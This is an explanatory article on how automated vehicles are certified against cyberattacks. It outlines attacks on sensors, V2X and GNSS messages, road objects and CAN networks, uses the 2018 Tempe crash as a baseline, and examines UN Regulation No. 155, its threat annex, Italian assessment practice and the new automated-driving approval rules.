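# Cybersecurity certification of automated vehicles: attacks on sensors, communications, road objects and in-vehicle networks

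## How an automated vehicle senses, communicates and gets approved

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. The system depends on sensors, radio signals and a network of small computers, any of which an attacker can try to corrupt. Cybersecurity certification is the part of vehicle approval that establishes, before a model goes on sale, that its maker has looked for the plausible attacks and dealt with them adequately. In Europe a public authority does this, and the main international rule is UN Regulation No. 155, which includes a list of threats. In the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

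Attackers can target an automated vehicle in four broad ways. They can send light, sound or radio energy into a sensor, forge the messages the vehicle receives, alter objects on the road so that software misreads them, or break into the vehicle's internal network. The differences are easiest to see by tracing one decision, braking for a pedestrian, from the first sensor signal to the brakes.

### Sensors and radio links

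Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The light covers the distance *d* twice, so the echo arrives after 2*d*/*c* (where *c* is the speed of light), about two thirds of a microsecond for an object 100 metres away. Many such measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures distance with radio waves and also gets an object's speed from the change in the echo's frequency. It works well in darkness and fog but gives a coarse picture of shape. Cameras record colour and brightness. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, but of these sensors only cameras can pick up the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound over a few metres and are used for parking and other close manoeuvres.

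In March 2018 a test vehicle of Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, so the car's equipment is unusually well documented. The car carried one lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres, eleven cameras, and twelve ultrasonic sensors with a range of 5 metres.

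A receiver for satellite positioning (GNSS, which includes GPS and Galileo) transmits nothing. It compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and its clock error. Vehicle designs differ in how much they rely on the result. Uber's car used GPS to find its position when the operator switched the system on. After that, it located itself mainly by matching lidar data to a stored map, and it refined the position with accelerometers and gyroscopes. A false satellite signal would presumably have affected that car less while driving than it would a car that navigates by GNSS throughout.

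V2X ("vehicle to everything") communication lets a vehicle exchange radio messages with other vehicles, roadside equipment or pedestrians' devices. A car can broadcast its position, speed and heading several times a second, and a traffic light can broadcast when it will change. Vehicles can therefore receive information about things beyond their line of sight, such as a car braking hard around a bend. However, the receiver relies entirely on what the sender reports, because it doesn't measure any of this information itself.

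### From a pedestrian to the brakes

*Testing and certification of automated vehicles (AV)* (Baldini, 2020), a report for the European Commission's research centre, divides the work of an automated vehicle into five functions: perceiving the environment, interpreting it, reasoning about it, deciding, and executing the decision. An attacker can target each of them. The car in Tempe hit the pedestrian at 39 mph without any attack on these functions, which makes the crash a useful baseline.

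An automated vehicle first has to perceive its surroundings. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) and, at that speed, was about 110 metres away. Software then has to turn the raw returns into an object with a class, a position and a speed. Two of the four attack classes target this process. The first sends energy into a sensor to corrupt its measurement. Spoofing makes a sensor or receiver accept a false signal as real, as when a laser produces lidar points where there is nothing. Jamming drowns out the real signal so that the sensor or receiver yields nothing usable, as when a laser blinds a camera. The second class uses a physical adversarial object, such as a doctored sign, which the camera records accurately but the perception model misinterprets.

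Sensor fusion combines the sensor streams into one list of objects. Uber's software prioritised some sensors over others and recent observations over older ones. In principle, fusion also makes attacks harder, because an attacker has to fool two or three kinds of sensor consistently, but it is an imperfect defence. The survey *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that systems with multi-sensor fusion are susceptible too, as are "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network replaces most of the separate steps. Forged messages can also enter at around this stage. A false V2X message can add a vehicle that does not exist, and a false satellite signal can shift the car's estimate of its own position.

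Next the system predicts where each object will go, and the Tempe car failed at this step. Its software switched several times between classifying the woman as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement. Without that record, it often treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

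By the time the planning software had to find a manoeuvre, the car was too close to stop within its braking limits. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². At 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s, a car braking steadily at that rate needs *v*²/2*a*, about 27 metres, to stop, but only 23 metres remained in the 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. By design, the software first held back for one second to verify the hazard or let the operator take over, then sounded an alert and began planning a gentle slowdown. It had already spent four seconds confused about what the pedestrian was and where she was going, and in that time the car had used up the distance it needed to brake. An attacker could therefore cause a similar collision by confusing the software, without hiding the pedestrian from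 it.

If the planner had ordered a full stop, a controller would have turned the order into a braking demand and sent it to the brakes' electronic control unit (ECU), an embedded computer that runs one vehicle function. In many cars, such commands travel over a CAN bus, a shared network on which ECUs exchange short messages with data such as wheel speed, steering angle, pedal position and braking demands. Each message carries an identifier that marks its content and priority, and every unit on the bus can read it. CAN has no built-in way to authenticate senders, so a unit that receives a correctly formed brake command cannot determine from the message alone which unit sent it.

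In the fourth class of attack, an intruder with access to the in-vehicle network can bypass the sensors and the planner and issue commands directly, or alter the software of a control unit. Physical access is not always necessary, since Baldini cites researchers who in 2015 remotely took control of some components of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee. Legitimate commands can also conflict. According to Volvo and Uber, the brake module in the Tempe car had no rule for choosing between braking commands from Volvo's emergency braking and from Uber's system. This was one of two reasons for switching Volvo's system off during automated driving; the other was possible interference between the radars. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its own system avoided the collision in 17.

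The boundaries between the four classes are sometimes unclear. The working test is what the attack makes false. A sensor attack falsifies the physical measurement, and a message attack falsifies the content of a message that the receiver decodes correctly. If the measurement and message are both accurate but the scene itself has been doctored, the attacker has altered an object. Shining a beam into a camera lens is therefore a sensor attack, while projecting an image onto the road surface alters an object. A V2X message that gives a false position for a car is a forgery, but one that exploits a software bug to run the attacker's code is an intrusion. Jamming a satellite receiver is physically a sensor attack, but it makes more sense to treat it with satellite spoofing because both target the same receiver and much the same cross-checks apply.

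### Component-level and system-level effects

An attack has a component-level effect when it causes an error in one part of the vehicle, such as a sign detector missing a sign. It has a system-level effect when it changes how the whole vehicle drives, for example by making it run a stop sign or brake for no reason. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of 53 papers, stress that the first does not necessarily lead to the second. A detector may miss an object only while it is too far away to matter, or the tracking software may fill in the missed detections. The system-level harms they count include collisions, traffic violations and a car that stays stopped in the road because it wrongly detects an obstacle.

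An altered sign can defeat a detector most of the time without making the car miss its stop. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) took altered stop signs from earlier research, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective alteration defeated its detector 71.2% of the time, but no simulated car crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The detectors failed mostly at long range. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one of the detectors under attack still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, early enough for the tracker to register it.

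Even the 71.2% is less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over nine distance bands and the detector found almost no stop signs beyond 20 metres, altered or not. Averaged the same way, the published detection rates for the unaltered sign give a miss rate of about 66%.

Altered signs can still cause harm. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and camera position, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the vehicle as a whole still failed. A certifier who looks only at component scores can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

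### What changes when nobody is driving

The engineering society SAE defines the usual scale of automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but at both levels the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system, such as the one in a driverless taxi, needs no driver inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

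For security, the important step in automation is the one at which the driver stops watching the road. False radar echoes and forged V2X messages don't change what an attentive driver sees, so a driver who sees an empty road can override a car that is braking for a phantom obstacle. Without that driver, nobody is expected to notice the false reading. The vehicle has to detect the deception from its own data, part of which the attacker controls, and then respond safely. Usually that means reaching a mitigated risk condition (older texts say minimal risk condition), the stable, stopped state to which an ADS brings the vehicle when it cannot safely continue. However, a stopped car can be enough for an attacker who only wants to block a road.

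The human backstop is not reliable, though. In the Tempe crash, the operator was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB treated this as a typical effect of automation, which makes the people who supervise it complacent. So human supervision protects Level 2 cars only some of the time.

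### Who approves the vehicle

Under type approval, a public authority confirms before sale that a vehicle type meets the rules. The manufacturer designs the vehicle, supplies the evidence and applies for approval. A technical service, which is a test organisation that the authority designates, audits the manufacturer and tests the vehicle. According to *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, from the German carmakers' association VDA, the technical service writes a report and the authority issues the approval on that basis. The authority, such as Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, can also withdraw an approval, and it must make sure that cars leaving the factory continue to match the approved type. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each car, which under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) certifies that the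 car conforms to the approved type.

Approval rests mostly on a UN treaty, the 1958 Agreement, and on mutual recognition. If one country approves a system under a UN regulation, every other country that applies the same regulation accepts the approval. The carmakers' world federation, OICA (2015), points out that this spares manufacturers repeated tests. Mutual recognition is uncontroversial for a headlamp, but assessing cybersecurity evidence takes much more judgement, such as deciding whether a risk analysis is thorough enough. The other countries accept the judgement of whichever authority granted the approval.

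The United States uses self-certification, under which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. The manufacturer must by law exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. The road safety agency, NHTSA, issues no approvals, though it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* defends the system as cheaper and quicker to bring new safety technology to market. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers and is therefore not neutral, calls it "trust-but verify", as opposed to the "verify-but-trust" of type approval. These labels fairly describe when verification happens, but self-certification can only be as demanding as the standard behind it, and NTSB noted in its Tempe report that federal safety standards for automated driving systems were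 lacking.

The United States stayed outside the 1958 Agreement because self-certification is incompatible with it. A second treaty, the 1998 Agreement, lets countries without type approval share technical rules. The approval rules for automated driving, which the UN's vehicle forum approved in June 2026, therefore have a version for each treaty. UN Regulation No. 155 belongs only to the 1958 Agreement. Baldini counted 54 parties to which it would apply, not including the United States or Canada.

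## UN Regulation No. 155 and its list of threats

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage the cyber risks of their vehicles and to convince an approval authority that they do so. It covers cars, buses, trucks, trailers and motorcycles if they have at least one ECU, and it contains no separate requirements for automated vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems themselves. In the EU, Regulation No. 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority.

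The Vehicle Certification Agency calls Regulation No. 155 audit-based because the approval authority examines the manufacturer's management system and interviews the people involved. The manufacturer needs a certificate for that system and then an approval for each vehicle type. Unlike most vehicle regulations, Regulation No. 155 sets no physical limits, such as a braking distance, that a vehicle can be tested against.

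The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) consolidates the text up to its third supplement, which took effect on 10 January 2025. It defines cyber security as the protection of road vehicles and their functions against cyber threats to "electrical or electronic components". This definition fairly easily covers a laser pulse fired into a lidar, because the pulse acts on an electronic component. Whether it also covers an altered stop sign is a matter of interpretation, because the sign leaves every component working as designed.

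### The manufacturer's certificate

Before considering any vehicle for approval, the authority audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system (CSMS), meaning its processes for managing cyber risks. The manufacturer has to show that it can identify, rate and treat risks to its vehicles, test its defences, keep its assessments current, and watch for attacks on cars already on the road. It must also manage the risks that its suppliers introduce. It has to deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days.

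These duties last as long as any vehicle of the type remains in use, which may be long after production ends. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the papers of the UN's vehicle forum, Germany asked the forum in May 2026 what the legal basis is for duties that continue after production ends, and what happens to safety if a manufacturer goes out of business.

If the audit succeeds, the authority issues a certificate of compliance, valid for at most three years. It can check the system again at any time and withdraw the certificate. A lapsed or withdrawn certificate counts as a modification of the approvals that depend on it, and the authority may then withdraw those as well.

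### From risk assessment to approval

A manufacturer applying for approval of a vehicle type must hold a valid certificate relevant to that type. The regulation makes an exception for cars, trucks and trailers first approved before July 2024. If the manufacturer could show that it had been unable to develop the type under a certified system, it only had to demonstrate that it had "adequately considered" cybersecurity during development. The exception also covers later extensions of those approvals, so older electronic architectures can stay in production under this weaker requirement.

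Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to identify the critical elements of the vehicle and carry out an "exhaustive" assessment of the risks to them, including risks from their interactions with each other and with outside systems. The manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5, the regulation's threat list, as well as "any other relevant risk". Manufacturers rate each risk by its impact and by how feasible the attack is.

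Paragraph 7.3.4 requires proportionate mitigations, including every mitigation in Annex 5 that is relevant to the risks the manufacturer has identified. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another appropriate one. The annex is therefore a default, and a manufacturer can argue for a better defence. Paragraph 7.3.7 also requires the vehicle to have measures that detect and prevent attacks, help the manufacturer monitor them, and preserve data for later investigation.

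Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of these measures (paragraph 7.3.6). The regulation does not specify test methods, the number of tests or a pass mark, as a braking rule would. The manufacturer proposes them, and the authority judges whether they are good enough.

The authority or its technical service then checks that the manufacturer's documents show how it gathered information from its suppliers, what risks it found, what it did about them, how its tests turned out, and how the vehicle detects attacks and logs data about them (paragraph 5.1.1). The authority or technical service also has to test a vehicle of the type, alone or together with the manufacturer, to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented (paragraph 5.1.2). The testers work by sampling, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated as high,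 though they may look at others.

The manufacturer's ratings therefore influence what the authority tests. Suppose a manufacturer rates laser spoofing of its lidar as a low risk because the attacker would need special equipment and skill. The testers then have little reason to include it in the sample, and if the manufacturer has documented no specific defence against it, they have no measure to verify. A sceptical technical service can still test risks that the manufacturer rated lower, but the regulation does not require it to.

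Under paragraph 5.1.3, the authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment was not exhaustive. This expressly covers an assessment that did not consider all the threats in Annex 5. The authority must also refuse if the manufacturer left an identified risk without proportionate protection, tested too little, or did not secure the parts of the vehicle's computing system, if any, set aside for aftermarket software. Paragraph 5.1.4 also requires refusal if the authority has too little information to judge the vehicle's security.

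After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirms that its mitigations still work (paragraph 7.4). The authority verifies the report and can require the manufacturer to remedy any problems. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate. The authority should learn through these reports about attacks that researchers publish after a car goes on sale, provided the manufacturer finds them through its monitoring and considers them relevant.

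Fixing a weakness in cars already sold often means changing their software. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to run an audited software update management system, so that updated vehicles remain secure, safe and in line with their approvals. A software identification number, the RXSWIN, links a vehicle's software to the type approvals it affects and helps inspectors check whether a car still runs the approved software. The 01 series of amendments makes the number mandatory where it applies. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in November 2026 Japan proposed wording to clarify that each number must be easy to read through the car's standard diagnostic port.

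### How Italy applies the rule

The regulation uses words such as "appropriate", "sufficient" and "proportionate", which leave each authority to decide what it will accept. The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) shows how the Italian approval authority, part of that ministry, does this. Its assessors give each requirement 2, 1 or 0 points and calculate the average. In the CSMS audit, an average of at least 1.7 passes, while an average between 1.4 and 1.7 leads to corrective action and one repeat audit. An average below 1.4 fails, as does a score of 0 on any requirement.

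The CSMS checklist has 14 requirements, so a manufacturer can pass with full marks on ten and partial marks on four. For the vehicle type, there are eight requirements, the same threshold of 1.7 and no middle band, so at most two requirements may get partial marks. All eight carry the same weight, so an exhaustive risk assessment counts no more than the choice of standard cryptographic modules. A vehicle could pass with only partial marks for the risk assessment, even though the rest of the approval depends on it.

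The Italian technical service selects some of the physical tests that the manufacturer or an accredited laboratory has already carried out and has them repeated under its supervision, normally with help from outside experts, rather than designing new attacks. It bases the selection on the risk analysis and the earlier results, with particular attention to Annex 5. The guidelines allow at most three days for reviewing the documents, three for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests. Two days may be enough to confirm a few defences, but they leave hardly any time to look for weaknesses that the manufacturer missed.

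The assessment team has two or three members. Its cybersecurity expert needs a master's degree in engineering or architecture (or an equivalent), five years at a technical service, in-depth knowledge of the regulation and of cybersecurity standards, and a course of at least 40 hours. The course covers the regulation and ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's standard for cybersecurity engineering. The guidelines don't require experience with sensors or machine perception, the targets of two of the four attack classes.

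The guidelines also draw on an interpretation document that the UN forum adopted, and some of its readings are lenient. A manufacturer that considers a listed threat may rate the risk as "not relevant" or negligible, and can then argue that the threat needs no mitigation. Measures to detect and prevent attacks may be outside the vehicle, for example on the manufacturer's servers. Some may be introduced after an attack, once the manufacturer has analysed it and can protect the rest of the fleet. Allowing a later response is sensible for a virus that spreads over weeks, but it does little to protect a driverless car that has a second or two to work out whether the obstacle ahead is real.

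The interpretation is strict in other respects. The Italian assessors should treat the risk treatment requirement as unmet if a manufacturer picks its mitigations from a catalogue without considering how they contribute to the vehicle's security. They should also treat the testing requirement as unmet if the manufacturer assumes a system is secure because nothing has gone wrong so far.

### Shared methods and separate thresholds

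Other countries recognise Italy's approvals, so they have an interest in how Italy scores them. Authorities exchange approval documents through DETA, a secure UN database. The regulation requires each authority to upload its methods and criteria there at least 14 days before it grants its first approval, in enough detail for others to understand the minimum performance level it has adopted for each requirement. It must do so again whenever it changes them.

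After an authority uploads its criteria, other authorities have 14 days to comment. An authority that uploads at the last permitted moment could issue its first approval on the day the comment period ends. If an authority cannot take the comments into account, the authorities seek clarification under the 1958 Agreement, and GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. Each authority also uploads every approval it grants, with the supporting documents, within 14 days, and other countries may study and dispute the approval.

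Minimum levels can still differ between authorities, because the regulation sets none and authorities only agree on a common interpretation when somebody objects. Italy chose the average of 1.7. Another authority could demand full marks for the risk assessment or spend several weeks on tests, and its approvals would have the same legal effect. Carmakers that work with several authorities could in principle take a difficult case to the most lenient one. DETA makes this harder to hide from other authorities, but the public can't see the criteria unless an authority publishes them, as Italy did.

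By late 2026 the database held about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That total covers UN vehicle regulations in general and does not show how often authorities comment on each other's cybersecurity criteria. Countries without access cannot take part in the review. GlobalAutoRegs records that China raised this problem at GRVA in 2022.

### What the threat list names

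Part A of Annex 5 gives 67 numbered examples of vulnerabilities and attack methods, grouped under seven headings. Part B matches them with mitigations in the vehicle, and Part C covers mitigations elsewhere, such as on the manufacturer's servers. Most of the examples apply to any connected car. They include dishonest staff with access to servers, corrupted software updates, infected USB sticks, stolen encryption keys, falsified mileage, and personal data left in a car after it is sold.

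The table sets the entries closest to the four attack classes beside the mitigations that the annex prescribes, in shortened wording.

| Attack class | Item | Threat | Prescribed mitigation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged messages | 4.1 | Spoofing of messages by impersonation, such as V2X or GNSS messages | M10: verify the authenticity and integrity of received messages | shall |
| Forged messages | 4.2 | Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many vehicles | M11: security controls for storing cryptographic keys | shall |
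| Forged messages | 11.2 | Malicious V2X messages from vehicles or infrastructure | M10: as for 4.1 | shall |
| In-vehicle network | 11.1 | Malicious internal messages, such as CAN messages | M15: measures to detect malicious internal messages or activity | should be considered |
| In-vehicle network | 24.1 | Denial of service, for example by flooding a CAN bus | M13: measures to detect the attack and recover from it | shall |
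| In-vehicle network | 29.2 | Getting around network separation, for example through an unprotected gateway | M23: best practices for development, system design and integration | shall |
| Sensors | 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | M20: security controls on systems that have remote access | shall |
| Sensors | 32.1 | Tampering with electronic hardware or with the information a sensor collects | M9: measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access | shall |
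| Objects on the road | none | none | none | none |

The annex has several specific entries each for forged messages and network intrusions, two vague or narrow entries for sensor attacks, and none for altered objects. It does not mention lidar, radar, cameras, lasers or road signs, so it does not explicitly list laser spoofing of lidar or physical adversarial objects. Jamming of satellite signals also has no entry of its own, although an authority could place it under the heading on denial of service over communication channels.

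Item 16.3 is the closest the list comes to a remote attack on sensors, but its wording is ambiguous. "Short range wireless" may modify both "systems" and "sensors", in which case the item covers devices such as tyre pressure sensors that report by radio. The heading above it, which concerns manipulation of a vehicle's connectivity, supports this reading. Alternatively, "sensors" may stand alone and include lidar, radar and cameras.

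Item 32.1 gives three examples: adding unauthorised hardware to a vehicle, replacing a genuine sensor with another, and using a magnet to tamper with a magnetic sensor on the gearbox. In the magnet example, the sensor still works but gives a false reading because the attacker has changed the physical quantity it measures, much as a spoofing laser does to a lidar. The item's heading, which refers to the physical manipulation of systems, suggests tampering with the vehicle itself, although "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor" could, taken literally, also describe that laser and perhaps even a doctored sign.

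A manufacturer must still consider any other relevant risk, so the regulation can cover an attack that the annex omits. The omission mainly affects what the authority must show before refusing approval. If a risk assessment leaves out forged V2X messages, the authority can cite item 4.1 and refuse approval, but if it leaves out laser spoofing, the authority must first argue that item 16.3 or 32.1 covers the attack, or that an exhaustive assessment would have included it.

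### Where the mitigations fit badly

A manufacturer that follows the annex closely gets little guidance when a listed threat is paired with an unsuitable mitigation. Item 16.3 is the clearest case. The prescribed mitigation is to secure systems that have remote access, which makes sense for the other entries under the same heading, such as remote keys, charging equipment and telematics. But an attacker can blind a radar or lidar without logging in remotely, by sending energy through the same opening that admits the real echo, and access controls do not prevent this.

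The mitigation for item 32.1 has a similar defect. The matching entry in Part B repeats only the example of added hardware and omits the replaced sensor and the magnet. Measures against unauthorised access can deter someone from fitting a device to the car's wiring, but they can't prevent a magnetic field or a beam of light from reaching a sensor from outside.

Part B of the annex suggests a more useful defence against false measurements beside its entries on evading monitoring systems and falsifying mileage or speed. It states that correlating data from different sources "could" mitigate manipulation of sensors or transmitted data. Sensor fusion can serve this purpose in an automated vehicle, though imperfectly. The annex doesn't repeat the suggestion for entries 16.3 or 32.1.

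Attacks on messages are easier to match with a defence, but each defence works only in some cases. A receiver can verify the authenticity of V2X messages that carry a digital signature, but many civil satellite signals carry none, so the receiver must rely on other checks. Storing keys securely makes it harder to steal identities for a Sybil attack, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has obtained several valid identities another way.

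Nearly all the vehicle mitigations in Annex 5 "shall" be in place where relevant, but protection against embedded viruses and malware (M14) and detection of malicious internal messages (M15) only "should be considered". The weaker wording for M15 is notable because CAN does not authenticate senders. Read literally, the annex requires a manufacturer to be able to detect a flooded CAN bus and recover from it, but only to consider detecting a single well-formed malicious command.

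The general duty to detect and prevent attacks narrows this gap, since paragraph 7.3.7 uses "shall", but doesn't quite close it. The interpretation used by the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili lets manufacturers place such measures in their back-end systems, so the vehicle itself may be unable to detect the message in time. Whether that is acceptable depends on the risk assessment and on how strict the authority is.

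### What authorities have found in practice

Several of these gaps matter less if authorities treat Annex 5 as a starting point, and GRVA's early workshops took that view. A 2022 workshop concluded that the regulation's main effect came from its requirements on threat analysis and risk assessment. It warned that the regulation might achieve less if Annex 5 became the primary focus or a checklist, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the quality of the risk assessment crucial, and authorities have no common scale for judging that quality.

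Authorities have tried to narrow their differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), the workshops had produced a table of questions and answers about the regulation by January 2023, and France, Germany and Italy suggested adding it to the interpretation document. The question of when an authority should accept a foreign authority's CSMS certificate proved hard to settle. GlobalAutoRegs notes that participants were already debating it in 2022.

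That debate has since become a formal dispute. Germany described a case in which one authority issued the certificate and another approved the vehicle, and said this caused problems with assessment and enforcement. In May 2026, Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed making such a split a ground for refusal, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One authority would then examine both the company's processes and its vehicle, and the manufacturer would know which authority it must report to.

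Industry associations, including the carmakers' federation OICA, object that a company using several authorities would need several certificates for the same management system. They would prefer to let authorities agree to accept each other's certificates and record the agreement in the approval documents. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's working group on cybersecurity discussed the question in September 2026 without reaching consensus. The objection about cost is fair, but the German case suggests that an approving authority that relies on another authority's audit can have too little information.

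Much of the recent work concerns multi-stage vehicles, which a second company converts, such as a van that becomes an ambulance. In June 2025 GRVA heard about workshops on these vehicles and on how countries can handle software updates in their national procedures, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report from the GRVA Workshop on UN R155 implementation* (2025). Two more workshops followed in January and March 2026. The papers GlobalAutoRegs lists for them deal mainly with converted vehicles and separately supplied units, and none has a title about sensors or perception.

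These discussions led to draft amendments that would spare some added equipment from a full assessment, such as devices with negligible cyber risk that connect only through an approved interface, and ordinary household or industrial equipment that draws only power from the vehicle. In September 2026 GRVA adopted a text clarifying the regulation's scope, and the text is due for a vote as Supplement 4 in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). Authorities have evidently struggled to decide where one manufacturer's responsibility ends and another's begins, a problem that arises with conventional vans as much as with automated cars.

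A British proposal from April 2026 does concern automated vehicles, specifically the companies that operate them, such as a driverless taxi service that can remotely switch off a car's automated driving system. An attacker who breaks into the operator's computers could send the car unauthorised requests. Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but an operator is a customer, and the regulation doesn't define how to manage risks from customers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United Kingdom proposed amending Annex 5 so that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

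The working group did not get to the British proposal at its September meeting, but it invited participants to consider a general update of Annex 5. The proposal would revise entries on forged messages, tampering through communication channels, denial of service, unauthorised access and malware, but not the entries on sensors.

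## Approval rules written for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 155 protects connected vehicles, including those that cannot drive themselves. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two rules specifically for automated driving systems. Authorities in the 1958 Agreement will grant type approvals under UN Regulation No. 185. Countries in the 1998 Agreement write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) into their own law and may keep self-certification. Both rules contain the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software and approval tests.

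Both rules cover cars, buses and trucks, and Regulation No. 185 also covers some light four-wheeled vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum amended about ninety older regulations at the same time so they also work for vehicles without conventional driver controls.

### A safety case instead of a fixed test

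A manufacturer needs a safety management system, the safety counterpart of the CSMS. It must also write a safety case for each automated driving feature, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the feature is acceptably safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafting group's Japanese co-chair said at the forum's March 2026 session that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

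The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must cover ordinary traffic, critical situations, system failures and what happens when the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain. The rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over (ADSF-1) from those that don't (ADSF-2). If that person doesn't respond, an ADSF-1 feature must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition by itself.

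The authority reviews the management system, evaluates the safety case and may carry out confirmatory tests. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, welcomed this structure in its comments on the draft GTR, but warned that a safety case nobody reviews independently could become a "documentation exercise". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, argues that regulating a company's internal processes doesn't set a minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers would make subjective judgements.

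Both have a point, but Consumer Reports has the stronger argument about attacks. A team that overlooks an attack will also leave it out of the safety case, and an outsider is more likely to notice the omission.

The two organisations agree that the standard is vague. The draft required an automated driving system to be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that nobody has defined this baseline or explained how to show that a system meets it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance on the rules leaves much of this to the manufacturer, which should explain how it determines and applies the concept.

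The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also criticises the draft's simulation requirements, which extend to the qualifications of individual staff. Some strictness is justified. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors. That is reasonable for comparing two braking systems, but such a simulator can't show what happens when a laser adds false points to a lidar's data.

In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The drafting group still has to decide whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

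### What the human benchmark means for attacks

The comparison with a human driver is vague, but it is useful against several kinds of attack. A competent driver stops at a stop sign even if it has a few stickers on it. They wouldn't brake for an obstacle that exists only in a lidar's point cloud, or leave the lane because of a false satellite signal. A car that fails in any of these ways has driven worse than the benchmark, whether or not stickers or a laser aimed at the lidar count as cyber threats under Regulation No. 155.

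The draft also required, more specifically, that the system obey traffic rules, which applies to missed signs, and that it avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably, which applies to cars that stop for phantom obstacles.

The benchmark is much less useful for judging attacks in which an intruder sends brake commands over the CAN bus, because a human driver couldn't prevent those either. Regulation No. 155 is most specific about this kind of attack. The two regulations complement each other fairly well in theory, since one covers how the car behaves and the other covers how an attacker gets in.

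The benchmark helps only if somebody includes the attack among the situations the car must handle. AUTOCRYPT summarises the manufacturer's duty as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. A manufacturer could argue that it can't foresee every deliberate trick, but that argument is harder to defend when researchers have already published the attack.

### Cybersecurity provisions in the new rules

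The new rules include provisions on cybersecurity and software updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a draft of these provisions that the United Kingdom submitted in October 2025. AUTOCRYPT, a vendor, describes the GTR as treating cybersecurity as a duty over the vehicle's whole life, consistent with the principles of Regulations No. 155 and No. 156. This paraphrase is not the legal wording, and it does not settle whether an authority would accept an approval under Regulation No. 155 as sufficient proof of security or would also expect the safety case to address attacks.

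The difference matters most for sensor attacks and altered objects. If an approval under Regulation No. 155 is enough, the approval of automated driving has the same gaps as that regulation's threat list. If the safety case must also address attacks, an authority can ask how the car responds to a blinded camera, even though Annex 5 doesn't mention cameras.

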